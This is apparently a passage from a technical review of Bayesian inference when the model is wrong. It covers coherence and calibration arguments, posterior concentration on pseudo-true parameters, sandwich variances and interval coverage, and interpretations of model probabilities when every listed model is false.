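Another family of arguments starts from what a forecaster would bet. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), gives a version that goes back to de Finetti. A forecaster's probability for rain is 0.3 if they would regard 30 as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. The forecaster is coherent if no combination of bets at their prices is certain to lose. Someone who gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.6 would pay 120 for the two tickets and collect 100 whatever the weather. A set of bets like this is a Dutch book, and avoiding them all means obeying the rules of probability. Bets that both sides call off unless some condition holds extend the argument to conditional probabilities. (This fixes today's price for a conditional bet. That the forecaster should still quote the same price tomorrow, when the condition has come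 true, is a further premise.)

Savage reached a similar conclusion in 1954 from axioms about preferences. Under one axiom, someone who would prefer one act to another if it rains, and would also prefer it if it does not, should prefer it without knowing the weather. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Clarke and Yao note that people often cite these axioms as the reason to be a Bayesian.

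The betting argument's premises are that forecasters will take either side of a bet at their stated prices, and that accepting a certain loss is irrational. Neither premise involves a true model, and the conclusion is not about accuracy. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent, but Kadane would expect them to be wrong before many days had passed.

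The betting argument also falls short of what the convergence theorems usually assume. A finite collection of bets supports the addition rule for finitely many exclusive events, but the standard proofs use countable additivity, which extends the rule to infinite sequences of events and which de Finetti declined to require. In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) construct beliefs that obey only the finite rule and converge to the truth with probability one, but not almost uniformly. With these beliefs, the forecaster cannot set aside an unlikely group of sequences and then find, for every level of accuracy, one sample size that is enough for all the rest. Under countable additivity this is always possible. They also show that some beliefs obeying only the finite rule do converge almost uniformly.

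Savage confined his axioms to small worlds, simplified descriptions of the possibilities in which a person can survey all the available acts and their consequences, because he did not think anyone could apply the axioms to everything at once. Kadane's comment shows why a weather forecaster would need the same restriction. To state a complete distribution over future data, the forecaster would have to anticipate every observation and every new meteorological theory, and decide in advance how each would change the forecasts, which Kadane considers beyond human capability. A list of models is a small world in Savage's sense. Coherence rules out inconsistent beliefs within the list, but it does not help us judge whether the list was a good simplification.

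### Dawid's theorem on calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. If a rule selects infinitely many days, using only information available before each day's outcome, the forecaster must also assign probability one to the difference between the proportion of rainy days and the average forecast on those days shrinking to zero.

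In the proof, each error (the outcome minus the forecast) has an expected value of zero because the forecast is the forecaster's own expectation. Dawid divides each error by the number of days selected so far and adds up the results. The variance of this sum never exceeds $\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41, so the sum converges and the average error shrinks to zero.

A Bayesian forecaster's confidence in being well calibrated is justified if the model contains the true law and the prior covers all its parameter values, because Dawid shows that the forecasts will then be calibrated under weak conditions. He worried about forecasters who are just as confident without meeting these requirements. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's maximum temperature, and on 80 of the next 100 days the temperature is above it. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more such days is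 less than one in a billion. A sensible person would start to raise their medians. But each median already took the earlier outcomes into account, so Dawid calls recalibrating sequential forecasts incoherent, since it gives one event two different probabilities on the same information.

Dawid also found the theorem hard to reconcile with Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should give probability zero to something that might happen. Under the theorem, coherent forecasters give probability zero to their own miscalibration, yet miscalibration happens all the time. He recommended that forecasters treat their beliefs like a diagnostic computer program, using them while they work and replacing them when they fail. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts. He also wondered whether some coherent distribution could avoid the problem by never being miscalibrated.

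Oakes (1985) showed that no rule for setting forecast probabilities from past outcomes can be calibrated on every possible sequence. Belot describes a simple case that defeats any such rule, in which it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below one half. Suppose a coin likewise lands heads exactly when a forecaster using Laplace's rule gives heads a probability below one half. The first forecast is 1/2, so the coin lands tails. The next is 1/3, so it lands heads, and the one after that is 2/4, so it lands tails again. The tosses alternate forever. On odd-numbered tosses, the forecast probability of heads is always 1/2, but the coin always lands tails.

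Belot proved that such failures are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and dry days by as many days as they like. If one of them wants to spoil the forecaster's calibration, that player can always succeed by choosing weather that contradicts the forecasts for long enough on each turn. Belot concludes that Bayesian rationality requires people to be certain of success at a task where success is rare among the possibilities. His result is a good answer to Dawid's suggestion that the bad sequences must be sparse because computable Bayesian forecasters give them probability zero. It is weaker evidence about the world, because a typical sequence of coin tosses, in the same topological sense, has no long-run frequency of heads, and real coins do not seem to behave that way.

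Other critics doubted that the theorem mattered much. Kadane pointed out that no finite record determines a limit, and that someone with a complete distribution has already decided how to respond to every possible record. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that limiting frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that the certainty of being calibrated depends on feedback. People who do not learn outcomes as they go, and who regard the events as exchangeable, expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent.

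### The same arguments without a true model

Aitchison's and Doob's arguments assume that one of the listed models is true, so they don't apply when none is. The coherence argument and Dawid's theorem don't need that assumption, but they do require a forecaster with a full set of beliefs.

| Argument | M-complete | M-open, weak sense | M-open, strong sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | applies to the belief model only | true law is outside the average | no law to measure loss against |
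| Consistency and merging | needs a belief model with some weight on the truth | forecasters may agree on a wrong law | no law to find |
| Coherence | applies to the belief model | applies to any betting prices stated | applies to any betting prices stated |
| Certainty of calibration | covers the belief model but not the listed models | no full set of beliefs to be certain of | no full set of beliefs to be certain of |

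For an M-complete analyst, the same arguments apply to the belief model instead of the models on the list. Vehtari and Ojanen explain that, by the analyst's own beliefs, no forecast has a better expected log score than the belief model's. The analyst must be certain that the belief model is calibrated but can doubt the listed models. Someone who uses a simple regression for convenience may expect it to be miscalibrated and can coherently correct its forecasts.

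The coin that repeats its previous result with probability 0.8 is a weakly M-open problem for forecasters who treat the tosses as independent. Aitchison's identity still holds as algebra, so the posterior predictive distribution has the lowest average loss over the laws in the model, but the law that produces the tosses is not one of them. Forecasters with different priors will still come to agree. After 1,000 tosses, one with a uniform prior and one whose prior is worth ten heads and ten tails will give forecasts within 0.01 of each other, whatever the tosses were. Both forecasts will settle near 1/2, the model's best approximation, because posteriors usually move towards the closest law in a wrong model. Agreement among Bayesians is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

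These forecasters will even look calibrated, since about half of all tosses land heads. Dawid suggested a sharper test for this situation, using only the tosses that follow a head. Heads comes up on 80% of those tosses, but the forecast is about 50%. If the forecasters fully believed the tosses were independent, the theorem implies that they would be certain of passing this test. An analyst who knows the model is wrong but has no replacement need not be certain of passing, and can treat the failure as a reason to change the model.

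In the strong sense of M-open there is no true law, so KL divergence from the truth and convergence to the truth are meaningless. A bookmaker could still settle bets on the stream, and the forecaster's prices should still be coherent. But step-by-step forecasts always define a stochastic process. If that process were the forecaster's real belief, Dawid's theorem would make the forecaster certain of being calibrated, even though supposedly no law for the source is worth assuming. Clarke and Yao avoid this by treating each predictor as an action and the prior as a weight for how likely that action is to be the best one. The weights then need a different justification, based on results that hold for every sequence of outcomes. Vovk proves such results even for merging in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2008), with explicit strategies for the players in a prediction game.

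## What Bayesian updating does when the model is wrong

Forecasters who treat the self-repeating coin as a run of independent tosses all end up near a bias of 1/2, the value that brings their model closest to the true law. Most misspecified models behave like this if the source has a law at all. The posterior keeps narrowing as data arrive, just as it would for a true model, so a forecaster cannot tell from the posterior alone whether the model is true.

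### Where the posterior settles

Suppose that observations $y_1, y_2, \dots$ come independently from a law $g$, and that no parameter value of the model $p_\theta$ reproduces $g$. To compare two parameter values, θ and θ*, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each observation. In logarithms, this is

$$\ln\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{data})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{data})}=\ln\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}+\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_i)}{p_{\theta^*}(y_i)}$$

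By the law of large numbers, the average of the $n$ terms in the sum approaches its expected value under $g$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(g\|p_{\theta^*})-\mathrm{KL}(g\|p_\theta)$. If θ* is the value of θ that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(g\|p_\theta)$, this difference is negative for every other θ. The sum then falls roughly in proportion to $n$ while the prior term stays fixed, so the posterior density at every other θ shrinks exponentially relative to the density at θ*. Statisticians call θ* the pseudo-true parameter. If $g$ belongs to the model, θ* is the true parameter.

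For example, suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, and the model is a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and a variance fixed at 1. The expected log likelihood ratio between θ and 0 is $-\theta^2/2$ per observation, so θ* is 0, the true mean, even though the variance is wrong. A mean of 0.5 falls behind a mean of 0 by 0.125 per observation on average. After 100 observations the average gap is 12.5, which corresponds to odds of about 270,000 to 1 against 0.5. The gap varies across samples with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 5 if the true variance were 1.

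The argument compares two fixed parameter values, but a model usually has infinitely many, and some may fit a particular sample well by luck. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the conclusion still holds. The prior must put enough weight near the best distribution in the model, and the model must not be too complex, in a technical sense that limits lucky fits. The smallest KL divergence must also be finite, which fails if every distribution in the model gives probability zero to something that happens.

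Forty years earlier, Robert Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) had shown that the posterior ends up confined to a set, which he called the asymptotic carrier, that can contain more than one point. The posterior need not settle on one point in that set. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, but the coin is fair. The two values are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails, which wanders without limit in both directions. After 1,000 tosses, a lead of 30 for either side is typical, and it gives odds of about 190,000 to 1. The forecaster will be almost certain of one value most of the time, and will occasionally switch to being almost certain of the other.

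With a continuous range of biases, the forecaster in this example would have settled on 1/2. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point without a true model, and shows that this convergence holds under mild assumptions for exponential models, which include the normal and coin-tossing models. With some other models the posterior does not concentrate on the best value, which is one reason to temper it. Variational Bayes saves computing time by replacing the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) proves that, in the limit, this approximation centres on the same KL-closest value as the exact posterior.

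### Why the spread is wrong

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model is true and smooth and there is enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting value $\hat\theta$, with variance equal to that of $\hat\theta$ over repeated samples. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, is then also a 95% confidence interval, meaning that 95% of such intervals contain the true value.

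With a wrong model, two quantities that would otherwise be equal come apart. Let $\ell_n(\theta)$ be the log likelihood of $n$ observations. The first quantity, $J$, is the expected curvature of the log likelihood at θ* per observation, that is, minus the expected second derivative. The other, $V$, is the variance of the slope at θ* that one observation contributes. Geyer (2003), in *5601 Notes*, shows how they combine. The slope of $\ell_n$ is zero at $\hat\theta$, so a first-order approximation around θ* gives

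$$\hat\theta-\theta^*\approx\frac{\ell_n'(\theta^*)}{-\ell_n''(\theta^*)}$$

The denominator is a sum of $n$ terms and, by the law of large numbers, is close to $nJ$. The numerator is a sum of $n$ independent slopes. Their mean is zero because θ* maximises the expected log likelihood, and by the central limit theorem their sum is approximately normal with variance $nV$. Dividing gives $\hat\theta$ a variance of $nV/(nJ)^2$, or

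$$\frac{1}{n}\,J^{-1}VJ^{-1}$$

This is called the sandwich variance because $V$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$. Halbert White made it standard in econometrics with *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), where he also showed that the usual tests are invalid under misspecification.

The posterior has no $V$ in it. Its log density near the peak is approximately $-\tfrac12 nJ(\theta-\hat\theta)^2$ plus a constant, which is a normal distribution with variance $1/(nJ)$. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved this for a broad class of smooth models:

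$$\sup_B\left|\,P(\theta\in B\mid\text{data})-N\!\left(\hat\theta,\tfrac{1}{nJ}\right)(B)\right|\to 0$$

Here $B$ ranges over all sets of parameter values, and the convergence is in probability under the true law. The posterior variance matches the variance of $\hat\theta$ only if $V=J$. Differentiating the identity $\int p_\theta(y)\,dy=1$ twice shows that this equality always holds in a true model. The proof takes the average under $p_\theta$, so it fails when the data follow $g$.

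In the example with a variance of 4, an observation contributes a slope of $y-\theta$ and a second derivative of −1, so $J=1$ and $V=4$. With 100 measurements, the 95% credible interval is the sample mean plus or minus 0.196, but the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.2. The interval contains the true mean only if the sample mean lands within 0.98 standard deviations of it, which happens 67% of the time. More data do not improve the coverage, which is still 67% with 10,000 measurements because the interval and the standard deviation of the sample mean are both ten times smaller.

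The interval can be too narrow or too wide, and Kleijn and van der Vaart use this same model to show that the error can be extreme. If the true variance is 100, the interval covers the mean 16% of the time. If it is 1/4, the interval is twice as wide as it needs to be and misses the mean less than once in 10,000 samples. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that inference can also be either overconfident or conservative in models whose parameters vary between groups.

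The interval can be too narrow even when the model has the right variance for each toss. Each toss of the self-repeating coin has a variance of 1/4, as in the independent model with θ = 1/2. But successive tosses have a correlation of 0.6, which makes the variance of the frequency of heads four times as large as under independence. After 1,000 tosses, a forecaster with a uniform prior has a 95% interval of about ±0.03 around the observed frequency, and such intervals contain 1/2 only about 67% of the time. Analysts sometimes accept this kind of error knowingly. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) gives the example of models that replace a complicated dependence structure with dependence between pairs, because the full model would take too long to run.

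Misspecification can also affect the parameters of one model differently. Suppose a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance is fitted to data from a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. In large samples, the 95% credible interval for the mean covers the true mean about 95% of the time, because the fitted variance matches the real one. But the variability of a sample variance depends on the fourth power of the deviations, and the heavy tails make its variance four times what the normal model implies. The 95% credible interval for the variance is therefore too narrow and covers the true variance only about 67% of the time. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, for this reason, a single adjustment to the strength of the likelihood cannot generally correct every parameter.

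A subjective Bayesian might reply that a credible interval describes the beliefs of someone who holds the model and the prior, and is not a claim about repeated samples. That is a fair reply from someone who believes the model. But an analyst who knows that the variance may not be 1 does not hold those beliefs, and so has less reason to report the interval.

### What the wrong width costs

The posterior's width can affect decisions. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, compared decisions based on the usual posterior with decisions based on an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$ with the sandwich variance. In large samples, decisions about the pseudo-true parameter generally have lower risk, meaning lower average loss over repeated samples, when they use the artificial posterior.

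Suppose a planner must build capacity for an average demand θ, where each unit of idle capacity costs 1 and each missing unit costs 9. The best choice is the 90th percentile of the planner's distribution for θ. With 100 measurements from the example with variance 4, the usual posterior leads the planner to build 0.128 more than the sample mean, and the sandwich posterior 0.256 more. The average cost is 0.444 with the usual posterior, about a quarter higher than the 0.351 with the sandwich posterior. If idle and missing units cost the same, both posteriors would lead the planner to build the sample mean, so the average cost would be the same.

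Müller's result concerns decisions whose loss depends on θ*. It does not establish that θ* is the right thing to care about.

### When the closest distribution is the wrong target

Suppose that 95% of observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% from one with mean 20 and variance 1. An analyst fits a single normal distribution. The fitted mean goes to $0.05\times 20=1.0$, although only about a fifth of the observations are above 1.0 and the median is about 0.07.

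The log score produces this result because it heavily penalizes distant observations. With the variance fixed at 1, the loss is half the squared distance from θ, plus a constant. Moving θ from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the average loss on an ordinary observation and cuts the loss on an observation near 20 by 19.5. Weighted by how often each kind occurs, these changes are an increase of 0.475 and a decrease of 0.975, so the move lowers the average loss by 0.5. Jewson traces this sensitivity to the log loss growing without limit as the probability given to an observation approaches zero, and warns that removing one outlier or slightly changing the model's tails can lead to very different conclusions. In a sample of 100 with five values near 20, dropping one of them moves the fitted mean from about 1.0 to about 0.8, a shift of about twice the posterior standard deviation of 0.1 under the fixed-variance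 model.

A double-exponential model, also wrong, would have a different target. Its loss is proportional to the absolute distance from its centre, so its KL-closest centre is the median, 0.07. The analyst might describe the location parameter in either model as "the centre of the data", yet with unlimited data one posterior settles on 1.0 and the other on 0.07.

Which answer is better depends on its use. An insurer whose claims followed this pattern would need the mean, because total claims are the number of policies times the mean. Someone who wants a typical value would prefer 0.07, and if the values near 20 came from misplaced decimal points, the best answer would be 0. The data alone are not enough to tell which situation applies. Jewson declines to attribute misspecification to either the data or the model, since an outlier may be a bad measurement or a sign that the model lacks a component.

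The sandwich variance does not solve this problem. If the analyst also estimates the variance, the estimate converges to 20, and the interval for the mean from 1,000 observations is about 1.0 ± 0.28. This interval has the right coverage for the mean but excludes the median, so it will mislead an analyst who reads it as a range for the typical value.

### Parameters that have a meaning outside the model

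In economics and medicine, a parameter often stands for something that exists whether or not the model is true, such as the average effect of a treatment. White noted that his estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian should base decisions on the pseudo-true value in such cases. They set sampling error aside by assuming the researcher knows the distribution of the data exactly.

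In a simple version of the problem, the model assumes that two experiments measure the same effect θ. With unlimited data, one gives 2 and the other gives 4, so the model is wrong. Minimising $(2-\theta)^2+(4-\theta)^2$ gives a pseudo-true value of 3. But if the effect varies between people, and each experiment moves different people to take the treatment, the average effect in the whole population might be 1 or 5.

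Andrews and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value only for a researcher whose prior treats misspecification as negligible, and who still believes it is as small as possible after the data show that the model is badly wrong. Seemingly small changes to the prior prevent this concentration. Researchers with different beliefs about how the model fails will then disagree about θ even with infinite data, whereas the forecasters with different priors on the coin's bias come to agree.

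One response is to assume a limit on how wrong the model can be. Suppose the sum of the two squared errors is at most 4. With results of 2 and 4, θ can be anywhere from 2 to 4. With results of 1.7 and 4.3, which disagree more, the range shrinks to about 2.4 to 3.6, because even the best-fitting θ gives a sum close to the limit. Andrews and colleagues find this behaviour counter-intuitive, and propose intervals that are centred on the pseudo-true value and widen as the disagreement grows. These intervals have the right coverage on average under every prior in the class they study, in which the sum of squared errors contains all the relevant information about θ.

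Some parameters keep their meaning even when the model is wrong. In regression, Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 results imply that an analyst who assumes normal errors can still learn the true regression function when the errors are not normal. This works because the normal log likelihood penalises squared error, and the average outcome at each value of the explanatory variable minimises expected squared error whatever the shape of the errors. For the same reason, the wrong variance in the first example did not harm the estimated mean.

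### Parameters and predictions

Prediction does not require θ* to have an interpretation. As the posterior narrows, the posterior predictive distribution approaches $p_{\theta^*}$, which has the best expected log score of any single distribution in the model. The expected log score of $p_{\theta^*}$ is still worse than that of $g$ by $\mathrm{KL}(g\|p_{\theta^*})$ per observation. In the example with variance 4, this gap is 0.807, and more data does not reduce it.

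Correcting the posterior's width does little about this loss. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) start from Müller's result and study predictive distributions instead of parameters in *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models*. In the variance example with 25 measurements, using the sandwich posterior raises the predictive variance from 1.04 to 1.16 and lowers the expected log loss from 2.94 to 2.79. Using the right variance for the observations would have lowered it to 2.13. With 1,000 measurements, the sandwich posterior lowers the loss by only 0.004, because almost no uncertainty about θ is left to correct. So an error in the posterior's width matters for parameters but is minor for predictions, where errors in the model's shape or variance matter most.

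The true law of the contaminated data is a mixture of two members of the fixed-variance model, 95% θ = 0 and 5% θ = 20. A posterior predictive distribution is also a mixture of members of the model, so with those weights it would match the true law exactly. But the posterior puts nearly all its weight close to θ = 1, which raises the loss by about 9.3 per observation. Bayes's rule weights each parameter value by how well it alone fits all the data, rather than choosing weights that make the mixture predict well.

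An analyst can observe prediction errors. In the variance example, a 95% predictive interval also contains the next observation only 67% of the time, so after 100 observations the analyst would clearly see that about a third had fallen outside their intervals. The credible interval for θ has equally poor coverage, but the analyst cannot check it this way because θ is never observed. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) describes how more data increase confidence in an incorrect model, and proposes a prediction-oriented method of inference as an alternative.

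### Detecting a wrong model

White used the difference between $J$ and $V$ to test whether the model is true. If it is, the two should agree apart from sampling error. With 100 measurements in the variance example, the average squared slope would be 1, give or take 0.14, if the model were true, but it comes out near 4. For the heavy-tailed data, the test would have to include the variance parameter, because $J$ and $V$ agree for the mean.

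A model can pass the test and still be false. For the self-repeating coin, the average squared slope of a single toss matches the curvature exactly, so a test that assumes the tosses are independent misses the error. Dawid's check on the tosses that follow a head would detect it. An analyst has to at least vaguely suspect a particular kind of error to choose a test that can find it.

In simulation-based inference, the analyst cannot compute the likelihood and instead compares the data with data simulated from the model, often through a few summary numbers. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) uses a misspecified moving-average model to show how standard methods can go wrong. In such a model, each value in a series is a new random shock plus θ times the previous shock. If the shocks have variance 1, the series has variance $1+\theta^2$, which is never below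 1. No value of θ could therefore have produced a long series with variance 0.5, but a method that simply keeps the closest simulations will still return a posterior.

When an analyst finds a fault, enlarging the model is often the best response. Letting the variance vary would have made the first example M-closed. The 2025 review cautions that adding complexity indiscriminately can make a model harder to learn from, and Jewson points out that even some very complex models can be misspecified. The choice of enlargement also matters. For the contaminated data, letting the variance vary gives a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 20, under which a value above 17 has a chance of about one in 5,800, although one observation in twenty is that large. Adding a second component would have fixed the problem, but an analyst would have to look at the data, or know something about their origin,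 to think of it.

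## What a model's probability means when no listed model is true

Bayes's rule can still assign a probability to each model on a list when the analyst knows that every one of them is wrong. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, it gave 0.56 to the fair-coin model and 0.44 to the model with an unknown, constant bias. If the analyst is sure that the tosser's technique drifts, so that neither model is true, it is unclear what the 0.56 is a probability of.

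### The puzzle

Vassend (2019), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, derives the difficulty from the axioms of probability. Bayesians normally read the probability of a hypothesis as the probability that it is true. If the analyst's background knowledge implies that a hypothesis is false, its negation has probability one and the hypothesis has probability zero. When this holds for every hypothesis on the list, they all get zero. Bayes's rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, so no data can raise a prior of zero, and the divisor is zero too. (A uniform prior also gives zero to each exact bias of a coin, but there a range of biases still has positive probability. Here the whole range has none.)

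Vassend thinks the models scientists compare are usually all false. To estimate a tropical storm's highest wind speed $Y$ from its lowest pressure $X$, researchers use the equation $Y=\alpha(1010-X)^n$ plus an error term. Its derivation relies on physically impossible idealisations, so every choice of α and $n$ gives a false hypothesis. Linguists who reconstruct family trees of languages assume that languages split instantly and never influence each other again. They put prior probabilities on the trees even though they know this assumption is false.

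Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, presents the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: a positive probability for a hypothesis is a degree of belief in its truth, the hypothesis belongs to a statistical model, and that model is a strong idealisation, likely or known to be false. Sprenger regards the two claims about models as facts about science, and so gives up the claim about belief.

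Bernardo and Smith reached a similar conclusion. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, summarises them as saying that assigning probabilities to the listed models "does not make sense" outside the M-closed view, whether or not the analyst has a belief model. Analysts assign them anyway, and in 2013 Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder suggested that they report odds instead, since odds between two models do not commit anyone to the truth of either. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 are just as hard to interpret if neither model is true.

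### Closeness to the truth

A model's probability can instead be read as the probability that it is closer to the truth than the other listed models, which can be positive even if none of them is true. In 2013, the statistician Stephen Walker similarly proposed that a Bayesian analysis should aim to learn the pseudo-true value, the parameter value that brings the model closest to the true law. The prior and posterior are then about that value.

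But Bayes's rule also needs a likelihood. The hypothesis that a coin has a bias of 0.4 gives every sequence of tosses a probability. The hypothesis that 0.4 is closer to the truth than 0.6 does not, because it is compatible with many different laws. Vassend objects that Walker combines a prior for statements about closeness with a likelihood for statements about the bias itself, which Bayes's rule does not permit. (He adds that Walker was alert to the problem.)

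When no listed model is true, a model's posterior probability can differ greatly from the probability that it is the closest to the truth. Suppose a forecaster considers only two biases for a coin, 0.4 and 0.6, and 1,000 tosses give 491 heads. From equal priors, Bayes's rule gives odds of about 1,500 to 1 in favor of 0.4. But 0.4 is the closer value only if the true bias is below one half, and someone who started with a uniform prior over all biases would be only 72% sure of that. Calculating the probability that a model is closest requires a prior over laws that are not on the list, which an M-open analyst does not have.

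Vassend keeps the hypotheses and their likelihoods but changes the meaning of probability. He interprets the probability of a hypothesis θ as an attitude towards θ itself, whose strength is the probability that θ is closest to the truth. He changes the axioms so that the probabilities of the hypotheses on a list add up to one whenever one of them must be the closest. If the list contains the true hypothesis, and the chosen measure of closeness ranks it above all others, the new probabilities equal the ordinary ones.

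Which model counts as closest depends on the purpose. Suppose a builder wants to approximate the curve relating wind speed to pressure by a straight line, knows that the curve is fairly flat, and needs the structure to withstand strong winds. The builder should then judge each line by its largest gap from the curve. Some steep lines cannot be the closest by that measure, so they should get probability zero. If only the smallest gap mattered, any line that crossed the curve would be perfect, and steep lines would deserve more prior probability than gentle ones. Hardly anyone would use the smallest gap, because a line could be right at one pressure and badly wrong at the others, but less extreme choices between measures are common. One example is the choice between the mean and the median as the centre of the contaminated data in the previous section. Vassend accepts that an analyst's goals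 therefore affect which probabilities are rational, whereas Bayesians usually let goals affect only the loss function.

Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, finds Vassend's intuition basically right but thinks the technical details need correction. A more serious objection for forecasters is that reinterpreting the numbers does not change them. Bayes's rule still gives odds of 1,500 to 1 after the 491 heads, which is a poor estimate of the probability that 0.4 is closest. Vassend remarks at the end of his paper that the new interpretation may sometimes justify a different updating rule, because the standard arguments for Bayes's rule depend on the old one.

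The closest model on a list may also be far from the truth. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9, and the analyst thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.75. If it is 0.75, the 0.9 model is closer in KL divergence, so each model has an even chance of being the closest. Averaging their forecasts with these weights gives 0.7, but the analyst's own probability of heads is 0.625.

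### Supposing that the list is complete

Sprenger begins with the likelihood. A perfectly fair die would show two sixes in two rolls with probability 1/36, and people agree on this even if no such die exists. Following the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he explains that they suppose the die is fair and ask what to expect. He then applies the same idea to priors and posteriors. The 0.56 is how strongly the analyst would believe in the fair coin after supposing that one of the two listed models is true. The analyst can suppose this while believing it is false, so there is no contradiction.

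Vassend thinks that Sprenger's reading and his own are equivalent. When we suppose something false, we consider another possible world, and he suggests that the relevant one is the world most similar to ours in which a listed hypothesis is true. Any ranking of worlds by similarity can be turned into a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa. Vassend objects that Sprenger does not explain how to evaluate probabilities under a false supposition. Sprenger sees this as an advantage, because a general account of what priors mean should allow different ways of choosing them.

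The best objection is that Sprenger's account gives no method for turning a forecast that supposes a model into one to bet on, as he admits. For the self-repeating coin, supposing that the tosses are independent gives a forecast near 1/2 after a head, but anyone who knows about the repetition should bet at 0.8. Sprenger compares the analyst to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from the law of gravitation and then corrects for air resistance using experience and judgement. He is right that all scientific modelling has this problem, but for someone trying to predict the next observation, making the correction is most of the task.

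### Weights that are not beliefs

Another solution is to stop treating the probabilities as beliefs about models. Clarke and Yao do this with their prior, which weights each predictor by its chance of being the best action. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) describes a related approach by Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen, who treat models as actions an analyst can take rather than as unknowns. An analyst can choose a predictor without believing it is true, so the puzzle does not arise.

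However, the chance that an action is best is another probability of closeness, and it also lacks a likelihood. If a model's probability is only a weight, the axioms of probability give no reason to update it by Bayes's rule.

Steel prefers to think of the prior as expressing beliefs about which models would be "useful proxies for" the process that generates the data, and he does not see the M-open setting as a significant extra challenge for model averaging. But several models can be useful proxies at once, so their probabilities of being useful could add up to more than one, while model probabilities must add up to exactly one.

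Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, would rather do without model probabilities. They argue that good Bayesian practice resembles hypothetico-deductive science, in which researchers work out a theory's implications and test them. This requires checking and revising models, which both fall outside Bayesian theories of how evidence confirms hypotheses. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing" (2019)* traces the position partly to Karl Popper's view that scientific claims should face repeated attempts at refutation. Gelman had already rejected what he calls the standard view, which pairs Bayesian methods with the probability that a model is true. In a later blog post, *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference*, he writes that this probability is typically the wrong thing to ask for.

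Dropping model probabilities does not avoid the puzzle altogether, because the analyst still calculates a posterior over the parameter values within each model. If the model is false, so is every one of those values. Gelman reads a model's predictions as what one would see if the model were true, which is close to Sprenger's supposition. Dropping model probabilities also doesn't help someone who has five flawed models and needs a forecast tomorrow, because tests that all five fail do not show how to combine them.

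### The catch-all hypothesis

An analyst who is unsure whether the list contains the true model can add an entry for "none of the above", which is called the catch-all hypothesis. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed it in 1970 as a way to keep an open mind, and he advised against giving it a numerical prior.

The catch-all has no likelihood either. For the ten tosses, it includes a device that was bound to produce exactly the observed sequence, which gives the data a probability of one, and a device that could not have produced it, which gives zero. To get a single number, the analyst would have to average over everything in the catch-all with some prior, which would turn it into an ordinary model. Suppose the catch-all has a prior probability of 0.1, and the fair coin and the unknown bias have 0.45 each. The catch-all's posterior probability could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.992, depending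 on its likelihood. Whatever that likelihood is, the ratio between the posterior probabilities of the two listed models is still 1.29 in favour of the fair coin.

Sprenger points out that the catch-all does not solve the original puzzle. If the analyst is certain that every listed model is false, the catch-all gets all the probability, leaving none for the listed models. The catch-all can help only someone who thinks a listed model might be true.

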